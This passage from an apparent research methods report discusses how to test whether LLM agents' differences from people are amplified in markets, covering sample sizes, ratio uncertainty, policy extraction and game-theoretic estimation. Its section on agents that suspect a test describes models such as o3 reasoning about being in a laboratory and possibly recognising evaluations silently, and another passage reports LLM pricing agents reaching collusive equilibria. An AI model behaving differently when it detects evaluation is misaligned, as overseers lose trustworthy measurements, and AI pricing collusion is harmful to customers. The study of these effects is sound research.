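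The slopes in step 5 should include zero. At a slope of zero, forecasts have no effect on the price, so the group difference should equal the individual gap. If it doesn't, something other than feedback differs between the individual and group tests, such as time pressure. For a constant gap, the multiplier 1/(1 − λ) predicts factors of 0.51, 1, 2 and 21 at, for example, slopes λ of −20/21, 0, 0.5 and 20/21.

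Group size should hardly change the amplification factor in this market, but it matters a lot in games with several equilibria, so a full study would also need such a game.

Testing every combination of four slopes, three group sizes (6, 24 and 96) and five AI shares (none, a sixth, half, five sixths and all) would take 60 conditions. With nine groups in each, the study would need about 11,300 people. Changing one feature at a time, starting from groups of six with a slope of 20/21, would take about 1,400 people. This smaller study could miss combined effects, for instance if a small share of AI agents matters only in large groups.

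### How many subjects and groups

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of subjects or groups needed in each of two conditions is then roughly

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. In the example below, the group difference of 20 is close to what a constant gap of 1 would produce at a slope of 20/21. The standard deviations are made up.

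| | Individual test | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference to detect | 1 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 |
| Needed per condition | 1,570 subjects | 9 groups |

Each group counts as one observation, however many rounds it plays, because its members react to one another. Nine groups of six contain only 54 people. A t-test would need ten groups rather than nine, because it allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few groups.

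A gap too small for a single-agent test to detect can therefore still matter. With 100 people and 100 runs of an AI agent, the test would have only an 11% chance of detecting the gap of 1. A developer would most likely find no significant difference and release the agent, which would shift the market by 20. Larger single-agent tests would not help much, because keeping the shift below 2 requires a gap below about 0.1, and detecting a gap that small takes 157,000 subjects per condition.

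Researchers can get some of this precision with fewer people by running the AI many times, which costs little. At best, this halves the number of people needed, to 785. Asking each person for several forecasts also helps, but it reduces only the variation that comes from the same person answering differently each time.

Real data can be much noisier than the example. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared LLM agents with 298 human guesses from a two-player guessing game. The human guesses averaged 29, with a standard deviation of 28. If AI agents varied as much, detecting a gap of 1 would take about 12,600 subjects per condition, and detecting a gap of 5 would take about 500.

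### When the measured gap is close to zero

A study can have enough subjects to detect both the gap and the group difference but still estimate their ratio very imprecisely. Suppose a study with 1,570 subjects and nine groups per condition finds a gap of 1 and a group difference of 20, so the estimated factor is 20. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 1.7 for the gap and about 6 to 34 for the group difference. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a ratio, then gives an interval for the factor of about 6 to 73.

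The problem gets worse as the gap approaches zero, because dividing by a number near zero makes the factor very sensitive to small changes in the gap. With 100 subjects per condition, the interval for the gap would run from −1.8 to 3.8. The data would then be compatible with any factor above about 3 or below about −9. A negative factor would mean that groups differ in the opposite direction from individuals.

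Subtracting the gap from the group difference is much safer than dividing by it. Even with 100 subjects per condition, the result is 19, with an interval from about 5 to 33. This is good evidence that the groups differ by more than the individuals do, although it doesn't show how many times more. A sensible report would give this figure next to the ratio, or on its own if the gap's interval includes zero.

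If the true gap is zero in the situation tested and the two kinds of player differ only in how they react to others, a larger sample won't reveal the difference. This is why step 2 uses several price histories.

### Simulating large groups from a model's choice probabilities

Running thousands of LLM agents for many rounds is slow and expensive. Flint and colleagues avoided most of this cost in their naming games by extracting each model's policy, meaning its probability of choosing each word given what it remembers. In every past round, the agent's word and its partner's word form one of four combinations. With a memory of up to H rounds, the number of possible memories is

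1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^H = (4^(H+1) − 1)/3

which is 1,365 for the five rounds they used. They turned each memory into a prompt and read off the scores, called logits, that the model gave the two words. If the scores are w₁ and w₂ and the temperature is T, the probability of the first word is

e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

At their temperature of 0.5, a word that scores 0.1 higher than the other has a 55% probability of being drawn. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word with the listed probabilities.

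A thousand agents playing for 20 rounds make 40,000 choices, so a thousand direct runs would need 40 million calls to the model. The table needs only 1,365 prompts, or twice that if each is repeated with the words in reverse order. Flint and colleagues compared the simulations with direct runs of the models and found close agreement.

The method assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the listed memory and that its policy never changes. It is practical only with few options and a short memory. Extending the memory from five rounds to ten would require 1.4 million prompts, and using ten words instead of two, with five rounds of memory, would require about 10 billion. The model also has to answer before it explains itself, as the prompts in this study required. If it reasons first, its answer depends on what it has just written, so researchers would have to sample many answers for each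 memory.

Flint and colleagues add that their populations contained copies of one model, that any agent could meet any other, and that a policy extracted for one task may not hold in another. The first two are simulation choices that other researchers could relax by mixing tables from several models or by restricting who meets whom, but the third is harder to address.

Researchers can't directly observe a person's choice probabilities, so they have to model the human players with rules fitted to the individual tests. Simulated mixed groups also assume that people play the same way against AI agents as against the programs. Running a few real mixed groups would help check that assumption.

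### Estimating a game from simulated play

Policy extraction predicts what a given population will do. Empirical game-theoretic analysis can help predict which population to expect by estimating how much each strategy earns against the others. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the method. Researchers choose a limited set of strategies, simulate combinations of them many times, and enter the average earnings in a payoff table. They look for equilibria in the table, then add promising new strategies and repeat.

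One of their examples is a series of auctions with three bidders, who can bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to them. Only the number of bidders using each strategy matters, so there are ten combinations, and they simulated each one 10,000 times. When everyone bids 30%, each bidder earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70% earns 28.9, so nobody has a reason to switch.

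To test for amplification, researchers could treat different AI models and a rule that imitates people as the strategies firms choose between. With one AI model and one human rule, a market of six firms has only seven possible combinations, from no AI agents to six. A table of the payoffs in each combination would show the share of AI agents at which no firm gains by switching strategy, and researchers could then measure the group outcome at that share.

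Pricing experiments show why the share matters. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), sellers chose both a pricing policy trained in advance and a rule for adapting it during play. With equal costs, every type of algorithm tested, including LLMs, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. With unequal costs, collusion between sellers using Q-learning fell substantially once the sellers chose their strategies rationally. Earlier research that gave sellers identical settings had found that collusion survived unequal costs. A test that assigns every firm the same agent could therefore find an effect that would disappear when firms can choose.

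The method assumes that the chosen strategies cover what participants would really do, that participants choose the strategy with the highest payoff, and that the simulator resembles the market. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of players, since five strategies make 20,475 combinations for 24 players and about 4.6 million for 100. Wellman and colleagues describe ways to approximate a large game by a smaller one. One study used four or six players to represent up to 216 traders, and the error was small compared with the ordinary variation in the results.

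Too few simulations can also produce false equilibria. In another auction example, many appeared after 100 simulations per combination and gradually disappeared as the number rose to 1,000. This is a particular problem for near-rational behaviour, because the strategies earn almost the same. An estimated payoff table could easily rank an accurate forecaster below one whose forecasts are always 0.5 too high, although the two lead to very different prices.

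### Experiments that are already in the training data

Saxena and colleagues tested their models for prior knowledge of the 2008 experiment in two ways. They searched the agents' written justifications for telltale words, such as the name of one of its authors. They also gave each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what its main result was, and how high the bubbles went.

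Four of the fifteen models (o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) identified the original paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled the main result. None of these five recalled that prices had come close to 1,000. The other ten showed no sign of recognising the experiment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini had used none of the telltale words, so the search alone would have missed that they recognised the experiment.

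An agent can recognise an experiment without copying its result. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash knew about the human bubbles but forecast 60 or close to it when they played among their own copies. Still, such knowledge could make an agent's forecasts more stable in this market than in one it has never read about.

A stronger check is to change the game so that a remembered answer no longer fits, as Bin Tareaf did with altered payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on freshly generated payoff tables, which they can't have memorised. It also checks that a model's strategy stays the same when all payoffs rise by a constant or are rescaled, and that reordering the actions reorders the strategy to match. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* similarly multiplies every payoff in the Prisoner's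 Dilemma by the same number, for example turning 10, 6, 2 and 0 into 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

Altering a game can easily change more than intended. Trencsenyi and colleagues moved the range of a guessing game from 0–100 to 100–200, then subtracted 100 from the answers to compare them with the originals. But if the target is still two thirds of the average, the games are not equivalent. Someone who expects an average of 50 in the original game aims for 33. Someone who expects 150 in the new one aims for 100, which becomes 0 after the subtraction. An agent that reasoned the same way in both games would seem to have changed its behaviour. Setting the target at 100 plus two thirds of the average's distance above 100 would have kept the structure. People should play the altered version too, since it may also be harder for them.

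### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it works out that it is in an experiment. In the asset market, o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times across 1,800 justifications, mostly when reasoning about how to maximise earnings. A trading agent at a real firm would presumably not reason about laboratory markets.

People in a laboratory also know that they are in an experiment, so awareness distorts the comparison only if it affects people and AI agents differently. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the task is an experiment and giving others the same task as part of a longer, realistic assignment. If the gap between agents and people is similar in both versions, awareness probably matters little. But agents may recognise the realistic version as a test, in which case a similar gap wouldn't show whether awareness matters. Looking only at runs in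 which the agent doesn't mention a test wouldn't rule this out, because an agent can recognise an experiment without writing about it. Records of what deployed agents did would be better evidence, where firms are willing to share them.

### Which people, prompts and models

These comparisons often rely on very little human data. Five of the six human groups in the 2008 experiment had a bubble, but with so few groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%. Qwen3-32B had bubbles in 6 of 15 markets, and the difference from people could easily be due to chance.

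The results also depend on which people the AI agents are compared with. In the data that Trencsenyi and colleagues used, students guessed 35 on average, and professionals at economics and psychology conferences guessed 22. This 13-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between people and AI agents. An AI agent that averaged 28 would be about equally far from both groups. The most useful comparison is with the people the agent would replace, even if they are harder to recruit than students. Researchers could also run the whole design with two groups of people, to see whether differences between people grow as much as differences between people and AI agents.

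The prompt can affect a comparison between LLMs and people as much as the choice of people does. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research finding that the story around a game can dramatically change an LLM's strategy even when the payoffs are identical. Trencsenyi and colleagues estimated how many steps ahead players reasoned, and tested two models, each with twelve combinations of prompt and agent design. Depending on the combination, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average differed from the human average by 0.02 to 1.26 steps, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more capable model, by 0.95 to 2.82. The version closest to the human average was not the one closest to the spread of human guesses.

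Even a carefully written prompt is therefore not enough on its own. Researchers could collect instructions from about 20 likely users and run each one in both the individual and the group tests. Using different prompts in the two tests would make the ratio meaningless, because the individual gap and the group difference would come from different agents.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds its payoff tables from 80,100 simulated games between 13 models, the newest of which was almost a year old when the paper appeared. Cooperation rates have shifted a lot from one model generation to the next, and not always the same way. Teo argues that the differences between LLMs and people in standard games persist across model generations and prompts, but this may be true only of their general direction.

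The best way to keep the results current is to make the test easy to repeat. The human results from the individual tests and the all-human groups stay useful for years, so adding a new model to those comparisons takes only new AI runs. In a game with two different roles, 13 models make 169 pairings, counting each model paired with itself, and a fourteenth adds 27. The mixed groups are the expensive part, because every new model needs new people to play with it.

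### Markets that can end in more than one way

Nine groups per condition are enough only if groups in the same condition reach similar outcomes. If half of them have a bubble, as in Saxena and colleagues' mixed market, an average price describes neither the calm markets nor the bubbles. Reporting how often each outcome occurs is better, but it takes many more groups. Telling a 50% bubble rate from a 30% one with 80% power requires about 93 groups per condition, or 558 people in groups of six. If an outcome occurs in 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

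Researchers would need fewer of these runs if they chose the starting points. Wellman and colleagues recommend starting the search for equilibria from several different points, and the same approach works with real players. Groups could begin with a price history already at 60, 80 or 120, to show where the outcome changes from calm to bubble. If people and AI agents switch at different points, that difference is more informative than an amplification factor.

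### From the laboratory to a real market

A forecasting market with six players and one known price rule leaves out most of what firms do. Saxena and colleagues suggest adding tools and giving agents different information, but they argue that simple markets are informative about AI agents for the same reason they are informative about people. The size of the effect may differ in real markets, though, because the slope of 20/21 was a design choice. In a real market with a slope of 0.5, the same constant gap would produce a shift about a tenth as large.

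Researchers can test whether laboratory results transfer to real markets by predicting a price change and checking it. Suppose sellers on some regional marketplaces adopt a pricing agent earlier than sellers on others. Before the agent arrives, researchers could measure in the laboratory how its pricing differs from that of the human sellers it will replace, estimate from past data how strongly sellers respond to one another's prices, and publish the price change they expect. They could then compare prices on the early marketplaces with prices on those still without the agent. A wrong prediction would be hard to interpret, because firms don't adopt agents at random and the early marketplaces may differ in other ways. Customers and rivals may also change their behaviour. But if predictions based on laboratory differences were roughly right in several markets, there would be much less reason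 to doubt that the laboratory results transfer.
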